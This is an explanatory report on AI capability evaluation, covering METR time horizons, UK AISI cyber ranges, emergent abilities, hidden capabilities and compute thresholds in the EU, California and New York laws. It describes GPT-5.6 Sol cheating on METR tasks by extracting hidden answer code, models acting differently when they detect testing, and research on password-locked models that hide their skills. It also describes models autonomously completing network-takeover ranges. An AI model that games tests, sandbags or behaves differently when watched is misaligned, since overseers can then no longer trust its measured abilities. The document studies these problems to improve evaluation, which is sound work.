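The method starts by estimating, for each test query, the probability *p* that it produces the harmful behaviour. This gives more information than a single answer, because two queries may both produce a refusal when one might produce a harmful answer once in a hundred tries and the other once in a billion. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

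Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. The highest score tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected after release. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

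A factor of ten is a large error for many purposes, but the forecast is still more useful than a report that the test found nothing. The method depends on later queries resembling the test queries, so it does not cover an attacker who learns from each refusal and changes approach. Testers also have to define the behaviour before they can estimate its probability. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists several newer methods for studying rare behaviour, and notes that very rare behaviour is hard to measure directly, even with tests based on realistic conversations.

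### Incomplete elicitation

The success rate in these calculations also depends on elicitation, or how much of a model's ability testers manage to draw out. If a determined user could eventually get more out of the model than the testers did, the measured rate will be too low. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may score zero on a task it could perform, and testers can't tell from the score alone whether it refused or was unable to do the task.

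METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI models, expected its 2024 tests of OpenAI's o1 to understate the model's abilities, because the model had limited computing time and the testers had little time to improve the software around it. OpenAI gave METR (2026) more help with a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It provided a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual guardrails), access to the model's written reasoning, and a guide to setting up its coding tools. Such access makes it easier for testers to tell whether a failure is due to the model, its safeguards or a badly prepared test.

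The biology trial also had an elicitation problem. Two-fifths of the participants with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph of their cells might have helped a model diagnose a problem. Some barely used the models. Yet those who used them most did no better at growing cells, so heavier use would not necessarily have helped. Hong and colleagues think the novices may have lacked the skill to get good answers. They leave open how far exam-style tests overstate what a model can do for a novice, and how far their own trial understates what a better-trained novice could achieve.

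Some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so their scores may be a poor guide to their behaviour elsewhere.

### When the tasks are too easy

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model would succeed half the time. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes, METR calculates it by giving the model more than a hundred coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day and recording how consistently the model completes each one. The length refers to human working time and, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, does not measure how long the model can run.

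This works well when the horizon falls in the middle of the range of tasks. In an earlier report, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a likely range of 75 to 350 minutes. The result fit the existing trend, and METR judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessor.

To estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to half, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails. A very capable model completes most of even the longest tasks, so its horizon lies beyond them and METR has to extrapolate. METR therefore treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks. Few of those tasks are that long, so one or two results can change the estimate a lot. Longer tasks would help, but someone has to write them and measure how long each takes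 a skilled person.

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it scored these attempts.

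| How METR scores cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

When a model cheats on a test task, all three ways of scoring the attempt can distort the result. Counting it as a failure may make the model look too weak, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and the interval for the resulting estimate runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

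METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, so it relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing ones at software and research tasks, could not fully automate AI research, and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. These conclusions may well be right, but an argument from the trend would be least reliable for a model that had departed from it, and METR's own tasks were no longer a good check.

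### A mathematical model of late detection

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) offers a theoretical way to think about what happens when tests fall behind. The numbers in its examples are illustrative, not estimates of the detection rate of any real set of tests.

They place every dangerous capability on a single scale, *y*, with more severe dangers higher up. An AI system's true level at time *t* is *y<sub>t</sub>*, which testers can't see and which tends to rise as AI improves. The danger threshold is *y\**. The function *r*(*y*) describes how sensitive the tests are at each point on the scale. It is high where testers have put a lot of effort into good tests, and zero where they have none. The testers' estimate of the danger, *ŷ*, is the highest level at which any test detects the capability.

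The model assumes that a test for a level above the system's true level never gives a positive result. The estimate can therefore be too low but never too high. The probability that it is no higher than some level *y* is

P(*ŷ* ≤ *y*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y* to *y<sub>t</sub>*.

The integral adds up the testing effort between the level *y* and the system's true level. The more effort in that range, the less likely it is that every test there misses. Setting *y* equal to the threshold *y\** gives the probability that testers have failed to notice the system crossing it.

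In the first example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and the tests are equally sensitive at every level. A well-equipped group of testers detects the crossing, on average, 0.5 units past the threshold. A group with a quarter of that sensitivity averages 1.5 units past the threshold when it detects the crossing, and has just under a 10% chance of missing it completely.

Bova and colleagues then suppose that nobody has paid for good tests of the most severe dangers, so sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6. The weaker group now has a 40% chance of never detecting the crossing. The paper's figures imply that this group's sensitivity is 0.5 below level 6, so its total effort between the threshold and the top of the scale is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, and its chance of missing the crossing is e<sup>−0.9</sup>, or about 41%. The stronger group has a sensitivity of 2 below level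 6, so its total is 2.4 and its chance of missing the crossing is about 9%. If the threshold itself is in the poorly tested region, both groups miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

Tests well above the threshold help to detect a crossing that tests near it miss. If the threshold is level 5, a system that passes a test at level 8 must already have crossed it. Without these higher tests, a missed crossing may stay undetected while the system keeps improving.

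In the model, testing can fail in two ways. Testers can underestimate how dangerous AI is, and their error can grow quickly once systems reach a level with few good tests. They can also detect that a system has crossed the threshold only after it has gone well past it. Either failure can occur without the other. For example, if testers put all their effort into tests for levels beyond the threshold, they may detect a crossing reasonably soon but have little idea beforehand that AI is getting close.

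Bova and colleagues name several reasons why capability tests may fail to produce a warning. Competition pushes companies to spend their money on releasing products sooner and to keep testing short. Faster progress leaves less time to build tests for the next generation. Some severe dangers are technically hard to test for, and danger may rise abruptly even when capabilities improve steadily. Under a tight deadline, people may dismiss an early warning as a false alarm and then put their effort into justifying the dismissal. A company may also report a model's risk only after adding safeguards, and so present the model as safe because of protections that are new and unproven.

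One recommendation is to divide a limited budget between tests just above the current level of AI and tests for more severe dangers. Testers who follow only the current level tend to base each new forecast on an earlier underestimate, so the errors accumulate. Testers who watch only a distant threshold see no warning signs for years and may conclude that their work is unnecessary. Starting late also leaves less time to build the tests and less information about where to aim them.

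The mathematical model makes strong assumptions. It puts all dangers on one scale, although an AI can be good at hacking and poor at biology, and it excludes the false alarms that real tests produce. Bova and colleagues say that inferring *r*(*y*) from published tests is difficult, and they leave a full case study to future work. METR's shortage of tasks above 16 hours resembles the drop at level 6, but nobody can yet put METR's results into the formula and calculate the chance of a missed crossing.

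### Canaries

Tests below a danger threshold are more useful if they measure something that leads towards it. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose a way to choose such milestones, which they call canaries after the birds that miners carried to warn them of bad air. A canary is an advance in AI on which many later advances depend, so reaching one suggests that progress may soon speed up.

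The organisers first choose an event they want to foresee, such as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They ask a mixed group of experts what obstacles remain. Cremer and Whittlestone recommend asking each expert about their own work. A machine-learning researcher can describe the limitations of current methods, and a psychologist can describe what people can do that machines can't. The organisers turn each limitation into a milestone.

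Next, the experts draw a diagram with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would allow progress on the second. The canaries are the milestones with many outgoing arrows and the bottlenecks, where a single milestone blocks progress to something important.

One of their examples is flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge in a form that a system can retrieve, update and use in new situations. In their diagram, flexible memory depends on compact ways of representing information. It leads to learning continuously, reinterpreting old information, drawing analogies, and acting in settings where the results of a decision appear only much later. A monitor who saw rapid progress in flexible memory would have reason to watch these abilities more closely, before any of them appeared in a test for a specific danger.

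This could give governments more time than a threshold test, which at best shows that a model has already reached the threshold. But the arrows are hard to draw correctly. Cremer and Whittlestone say that working out how future advances depend on each other may be as complicated as a full research project, and they describe their own arrows as hypotheses that more experts should check. AI may also reach the event by a route that nobody drew. Someone also has to measure the canary, and flexible memory is a vaguer target than breaking into a practice network, so two laboratories could easily disagree about whether a system has it.

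### What tests have achieved

Defenders of capability tests can reply that tests have already led companies to act. In August 2026, OpenAI was evaluating Astra, a then-unreleased model. Test results and expert assessments led OpenAI to announce that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the High threshold.

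Before it had finished testing Astra, OpenAI paused work on the model that did not meet its stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the files that make up the model. Later in August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) again described the evidence about Astra as preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that further tests had established that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, a rating that required stronger safeguards.

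The Astra case shows that a test score with a wide margin of error can still produce a timely warning if the developer treats uncertainty as a reason for caution. OpenAI acted because it could not show that the model was below the threshold. According to Help Net Security, it had taken the same approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology.

The rule helps much less when a test misses an ability altogether. Astra's high test scores made people worry. If poor elicitation or too few attempts had produced low scores, OpenAI might have concluded in good faith that Astra had not reached the Critical threshold. A company can guard against this by keeping some safeguards in place whatever the scores. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes isolated environments during research, close monitoring while staff use a model internally,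 and protection against misuse after release.

The Astra case also depended on OpenAI being willing to apply its own threshold. The company wrote the definition, ran the early tests and decided what they meant, though it planned to bring in government agencies and independent testers before release. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, it announced in the same month that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the existing thresholds. Experience with Astra may well improve the definitions, but if the new Critical threshold is higher, a later model with the same abilities could receive a lower rating.

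## Why dangerous abilities can appear without a visible jump

Danger thresholds are most useful when a model's scores rise noticeably before it becomes dangerous, giving testers warning. Some important gains have not followed that pattern. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on individual hacking tasks. Sol scored 94% and Astra 100% on simulated network attacks, 85% and 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, and 51% and 52% on evading detection. Yet on a complete practice network that UK AISI built in 2026, Sol never succeeded, and Astra succeeded in every run it completed.

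Several mechanisms can open such a gap between what the usual tests register and what a model can do.

### Small gains multiply over long tasks

Suppose an attack has 32 steps and fails if any step fails. If a model has an independent probability *p* of completing each step, it completes the attack with probability *p*<sup>32</sup>. At *p* = 0.90 this is about 3%, and at *p* = 0.97 it is about 38%. A test of single steps would show a rise of seven percentage points, even though the full attack has become about eleven times as likely to succeed.

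When the model's success rate per step rises from 90% to 97%, its failures fall from ten in a hundred steps to three. The number of steps it can complete half the time is log 0.5 / log *p*, where *p* is the success rate per step. This gives about 7 steps at 90%, 23 at 97% and 69 at 99%. Once errors are rare, halving them roughly doubles the length of task that a model can finish. A single-step test can barely show this improvement, because a model that scores 97% can gain only three more points, even though that gain would raise its chance of completing the whole attack from 38% to 100%.

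UK AISI has tested models on a chain of this length with The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from scouting to full takeover, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded it as Anthropic's most capable model, averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10.

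Two months later, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the company planned to let anyone download it. The model finished once in ten attempts.

The table compares these results with the rate predicted by the multiplication. That prediction uses the average number of steps and assumes that every step is equally hard and independent of the others.

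| Model | Average steps, of 32 | Predicted completion rate | Actual completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |
| Best American models by July | 28.5 | 80% | 6 and 7 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few for any one of these gaps to be strong evidence, but the gaps are all in the same direction. The later steps may be harder than the earlier ones. Some runs may also have reached the limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) before getting to the later steps.

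If the steps are not independent, the estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose half of the runs begin with a good plan, under which every step succeeds, and the other half begin with a poor plan, under which each step succeeds 80% of the time. Average reliability is still 90%, but about half of the runs finish, instead of the 3% predicted by assuming independence. Whenever runs differ in quality like this, multiplying the average gives too low a completion rate and exaggerates how much a further improvement in the average will help.

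A single hard step has the opposite effect. A model that does 31 of 32 steps perfectly but can't do the last one has an average reliability of 97% and never finishes. If it learns the missing step, the average rises by three points and its completion rate goes from 0% to 100%. Something similar may have happened on Cooling Tower, UK AISI's other range at the time, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. The newer version finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

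An attack's success also depends heavily on whether the model can recover from mistakes. If it notices each failure and gets one more independent try, its reliability per step rises from 90% to 99%, and the complete attack succeeds 72% of the time. Mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues gave language models a simple procedure and all the facts they needed, and counted how many steps they could carry out. The models became more likely to err when the text they were working from contained their own earlier errors.

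The Last Ones favors models that retry, because it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. On a guarded network, a failed attempt might end the attack. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of practice networks and attack tasks, also reports more modest results for AI attackers. The systems tested completed a fair share of realistic tasks, but their results varied a lot from run to run and they struggled with long chains of steps after the initial break-in.

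For a monitor, the average number of steps a model completes is a better early sign than the number of completed attacks. Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, but it was already getting halfway. Scores on separate tasks are less helpful. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that Mythos Preview passed 68.6% of UK AISI's expert-level single tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 52.4%. That lead is clear but not enormous, yet only Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* notes that the two models were close on easier tasks.

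### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same multiplication lies behind an older argument about whether AI abilities arrive suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They plotted models' scores on various tasks against training compute. On some tasks, scores stayed near zero or the level of guessing while compute grew many times over, then rose steeply. Smaller versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, could do almost no three-digit addition, and success began at about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

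A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. An exact-match score gives credit only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, it gets a five-digit answer right with probability *p*<sup>5</sup>, which stays close to zero for a long time and then climbs quickly, even if *p* rises steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same kind of arithmetic by the number of digits that would have to change to make the answer correct, the models improved smoothly with size.

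Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the explanation in other ways. When they used many more test questions, the small models had low but measurable accuracy where earlier plots had shown zero. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. The researchers also made image-recognition models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

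This explains many of the plots well. It is less reassuring about danger, because many harmful acts succeed only if every detail is right. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number does not arrive, and an attack program that is almost correct usually does nothing. For outcomes like these, the exact-match score is the relevant measure, and the smooth one is useful mainly as early warning. But partial success can also cause harm. An intruder who completes 22 of the 32 steps in taking over a network may still steal plenty of data.

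A monitor would also have to choose the right smooth measure before anyone had seen the ability, and then know what value of *p* makes the complete task feasible. Schaeffer and colleagues already knew which task they were studying, so they could look for a smoother way to score it.

Rosie Zhao and colleagues, in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random starting numbers. On some tasks, the copies split into those that had learned the task and those that had not, with few in between. Larger models were more likely to have learned the task, and that likelihood rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model of each size, as companies do with their largest models, could see a sudden jump and be unable to tell how much of it was luck.

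UK AISI has found a similar pattern with inference compute. In its tests, no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a plot of completions against token budget would be flat and then rise. Yet when UK AISI averaged results over many hacking tasks, success rose steadily with the budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that each increase in the budget brings another group of tasks within reach. The average can therefore rise smoothly even if each task goes abruptly from unsolved to solved.

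### Dangerous skills that nobody trained for

The mechanisms so far concern progress on a task that somebody is measuring. A dangerous skill can also improve as a side effect of training for something else. Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) says the model was not explicitly trained to hack, and attributes its hacking ability to general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy".

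This is plausible because repairing a program and attacking it require much of the same knowledge. A programmer who fixes a security flaw has to understand which input triggers it, and an attacker needs that input too. Carlini and colleagues say that the same improvements made the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them.

One of their examples is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It was in the code that tracks which parts of a transmission have arrived. When another computer reported a range of parts as received, the code checked that the end of the range was plausible but didn't check the start. This was normally harmless. A second mistake could crash the machine, but only if the start of the range was both below one position and above a later one, which looks impossible.

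But the program compared positions by subtracting them, and very large differences overflowed, like an odometer rolling over. The program also didn't check the start of the range, so an attacker could choose a number so far away that the program treated both conditions as true. Mythos Preview found both mistakes and how to combine them. A model that could find only one of them would have had nothing serious to report.

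The skill appeared abruptly in Anthropic's measurements. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the Firefox web browser, but in several hundred attempts it turned them into working attacks only twice. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced working attacks 181 times. Anthropic also regularly tests its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst failure each attempt causes, from a crash at tier 1 to complete control of the program at tier 5. Opus 4.6 reached tier 3 once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten fully patched programs.

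People could also use the model's skill without having it themselves. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked the model one evening to find a way to take over a program remotely, and had a complete working attack the next morning.

Outsiders must take the account of the model's origins largely on trust. Only Anthropic knows what it trained the model on, and "explicitly" leaves room for incidental exposure, since training a model to write and debug a lot of code exposes it to many security flaws. Most of the flaws the model found were still unpatched in April, so Anthropic withheld the details. It instead published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its evidence, which will let readers check later that the evidence existed at the time.

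If the account is right, a monitor cannot rely on what a developer intends. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues had warned three years earlier, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. They therefore wanted regulators to cover models that could have such capabilities, even before there was proof that they did.

They also suggested that developers avoid large jumps in capability between model generations. This advice is sensible, but developers can follow it only if the jump is visible on some measure they use to plan training.

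There was a partial sign in March 2026, a month before the announcement, when Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. An attacker has to find a flaw before using it, so strong skill at finding flaws is close to what Cremer and Whittlestone call a canary. But Anthropic's remark, though accurate about Opus 4.6, could have reassured readers as easily as alarmed them.

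### Gains after the first test

A test result describes a model as it was on a certain day, with certain tools and a certain amount of inference compute, and all of these can change. In the newer version of Mythos Preview, the model itself changed. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of ten attempts, up from 3, which under the equal-steps assumption takes a rise in reliability from about 96.3% to 98.4% per step. With ten attempts for each version, luck could account for much of the difference, but the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. UK AISI concludes that notable jumps do not always require the release of a new model. A monitor who tests each named model only once would have missed this jump.

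Inference compute can make an even larger difference. UK AISI estimated the time horizon of recent models on its hacking tasks at a success rate of 80%. One model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 4 hours with a limit of 50 million. For the most capable models, the same increase raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14.

A fixed token limit affects long tasks most. Across UK AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. When a test has a low limit, the model runs out of tokens on the tasks that would reveal the most advanced abilities. About 8% of the hacking tasks in UK AISI's collection were solved only when the limit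 was at least 10 million tokens.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds outside hacking. The researchers gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, problems in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. They set token limits ten to a thousand times the usual size. When a model's working text grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary and carried on. It could also submit an answer, think again and submit another, up to 999 times.

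Larger token budgets substantially improved scores on several of the benchmarks, and newer models usually scored higher with plenty of tokens. A test with a fixed token limit may therefore underestimate each new generation by more than the last, and make progress look slower than it is. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, so a determined user could probably get better results.

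Extra inference compute doesn't help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. UK AISI finds that more compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. In the hacking tests, the models also received feedback on whether they had succeeded, which is fairly realistic for hacking but would not be for laboratory biology.

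The time and money needed to use a given ability can also fall quickly. UK AISI's hardest range is Zero Energy, the practice network on which GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run there took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median for the later GPT-6.2 Astra was 15.4 hours and $168. A tester who allowed one day per attempt would have recorded most of GPT-6 Astra's successes as failures.

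Anderljung and colleagues recommended repeating a model's risk assessment whenever significant new information about its capabilities appears after release. UK AISI now tests models at several budgets and is working on "minimum informative budgets", which would be large enough that raising them further no longer lets a model solve harder tasks.

### Abilities that ordinary prompting does not show

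All these gains require adding something to the model. In some experiments, though, a model had already learned an ability that ordinary requests did not bring out. Core Francisco Park and colleagues studied this in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), using small models that generate pictures of simple objects. They trained the models on, for example, large red, large blue and small red objects, then asked for a small blue one, a combination the models had never seen.

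Park and colleagues followed the training step by step. At first, the models got the new combination wrong when asked for it normally, but the researchers could already get the right picture by exaggerating part of the request, such as the colour, or by directly adjusting the numbers inside the model. Normal requests worked only later in training. The researchers describe two phases of learning, in which the model first acquires the ability and then learns to connect it to ordinary input.

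A tester who used normal requests would have concluded that the ability appeared suddenly at the end of the second phase. If a dangerous skill developed this way, a modest amount of further training might reveal it, and the gain would look far out of proportion to that training. Park and colleagues worked with coloured shapes, though, so their result doesn't show how often large language models have hidden abilities of this kind.

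In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues trained language models to conceal known abilities unless the user gave a password, then tried to recover those abilities without it. Better prompts were enough for multiple-choice questions, but only further training recovered the coding ability of the most thoroughly locked models. These were artificial cases, and a model taught to hide a skill may differ from one that has never learned to use it. Still, the result gives evaluators a practical reason to ask for permission to train a model further, as well as to question it. Evaluators with only a customer's access usually cannot do such training.

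### Was Mythos Preview on trend?

People who studied Mythos Preview closely disagreed about whether it should have surprised anyone. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball, who helped write the US government's AI Action Plan, calls the model "right about on trend" for its size and training compute. He points out that people had forecast expert-level hacking by AI for years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims about AI progress, also considered the model close to trend.

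Others treated it as a shock. In its report on the model, Anthropic describes "a striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many tests. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call its ability to build attacks a "step-change" and say they were most worried by its skill at combining small footholds into complete attacks. Ball himself recounts that the chair of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury Secretary called bank leaders to an urgent meeting about what the model might mean for financial stability. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded its earlier trends for hacking.

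Part of the disagreement is about which trend people mean. Ball compares the model with others of its size and training compute, while UK AISI compares it with earlier models by date. Both can be right, because a model trained with ten times its predecessor's compute can be exactly as capable as the compute trend predicts and still be well ahead of the trend by date. Ball gives no figures for the model's size or compute, so his readers cannot check his claim. Anyone outside Anthropic who lacked those figures in advance also could not have used the compute trend to predict the model's capabilities.

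An accurate forecast of average capability can also miss a particular danger. Suppose an index averages fifty skills equally. If one of them, the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, goes from 2% to 72% and the rest stay the same, the index rises by 1.4 points, which could easily be an ordinary month's progress. Someone who forecast the index correctly would have had no reason to warn banks about such attacks.

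Ball's strongest point is that people had foreseen more than the average. They had named hacking as a likely danger, and the US government had put it in a plan. But a defender deciding when to replace old software also needs to know roughly when the ability will arrive, which model will have it and what it can break. Even Anthropic, which knew its own models best, described Opus 4.6 as weak at building attacks only a month before it announced Mythos Preview.

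UK AISI later made a more specific forecast. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, it spent five months building a cyber range called Zero Energy with help from outside security specialists, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Its earlier ranges contained a route planted for the attacker to find. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had no such route and that specialists had reviewed the security of its design. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told the Guardian.

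UK AISI had experience forecasting hacking ability, which it had tracked since 2023, and it had already seen two models exceed its trends that spring. The simulated network was also somewhat easier to attack than its builders had intended. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines, and UK AISI had switched off one of Windows' main protections because it did not work well in the simulation. Nobody was watching the network for intruders. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization, but adds that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

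## Watching computing power, and detecting hidden projects

A regulator can also monitor what goes into a model, without waiting for test results. The first input that lawmakers specified numerically was training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication.

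Developers can count these operations. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. Together the chips do 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> useful operations per second and reach 10<sup>26</sup> in about 29 days. The company has to reserve the chips beforehand, so it knows the approximate total before training ends, and usually before it starts.

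Large amounts of compute are also hard to hide. Barnett writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips. Only a few factories make the best ones, and the chips need large buildings and a lot of electricity.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, describes two further reasons compute thresholds appealed to regulators. Developers could roughly forecast how much a model would improve with more compute and data in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, so regulators could estimate how large an advance to prepare for. And since only a few rich companies could afford the largest training runs, a compute threshold applied only to them.

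### Three laws and their thresholds

The EU AI Act has the lowest threshold of the three main laws. Its current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 51*, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The Act treats such a model as a systemic risk. The company in the example would pass this threshold in under three days.

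The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. A developer that has planned a large run should therefore report it before training ends. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Unless the Commission accepts this argument, the developer must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattack, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises.

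California's threshold is ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The law covers developers as soon as they start a training run they intend to take past this threshold. They must publish a report when they release the model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, including regularly summarizing the risks from internal use.

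Unlike the European rules, SB 53 does not require developers to notify anyone merely because they have crossed the threshold. California officials may first learn of a new model from one of those summaries or from its release.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same compute threshold and revenue test, and also requires large developers to register with the state, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. An earlier version defined large developers by their compute, but legislators replaced that test with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The change spares small firms, but it also exempts a company that has raised billions of dollars from investors and has nothing on sale yet. Such a company could train a very capable model and use it only internally, where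 outsiders would find the gain in capability hardest to see.

### How capability rises below the threshold

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was more capable, so a regulator who used training compute to judge capability would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

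Other capable models fall below the thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Both figures are at most half the European threshold, and DeepSeek-R1's is about one twenty-fifth of California's.

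Developers need less and less compute to reach a given level of capability because they keep finding better training methods and better data. Barnett reports estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 (Ho and colleagues, 2024) and 60 (Scher, 2025) each year. The table applies both rates, and an illustrative middle rate of 6, to a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today.

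| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | About 25 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | About 15 months |
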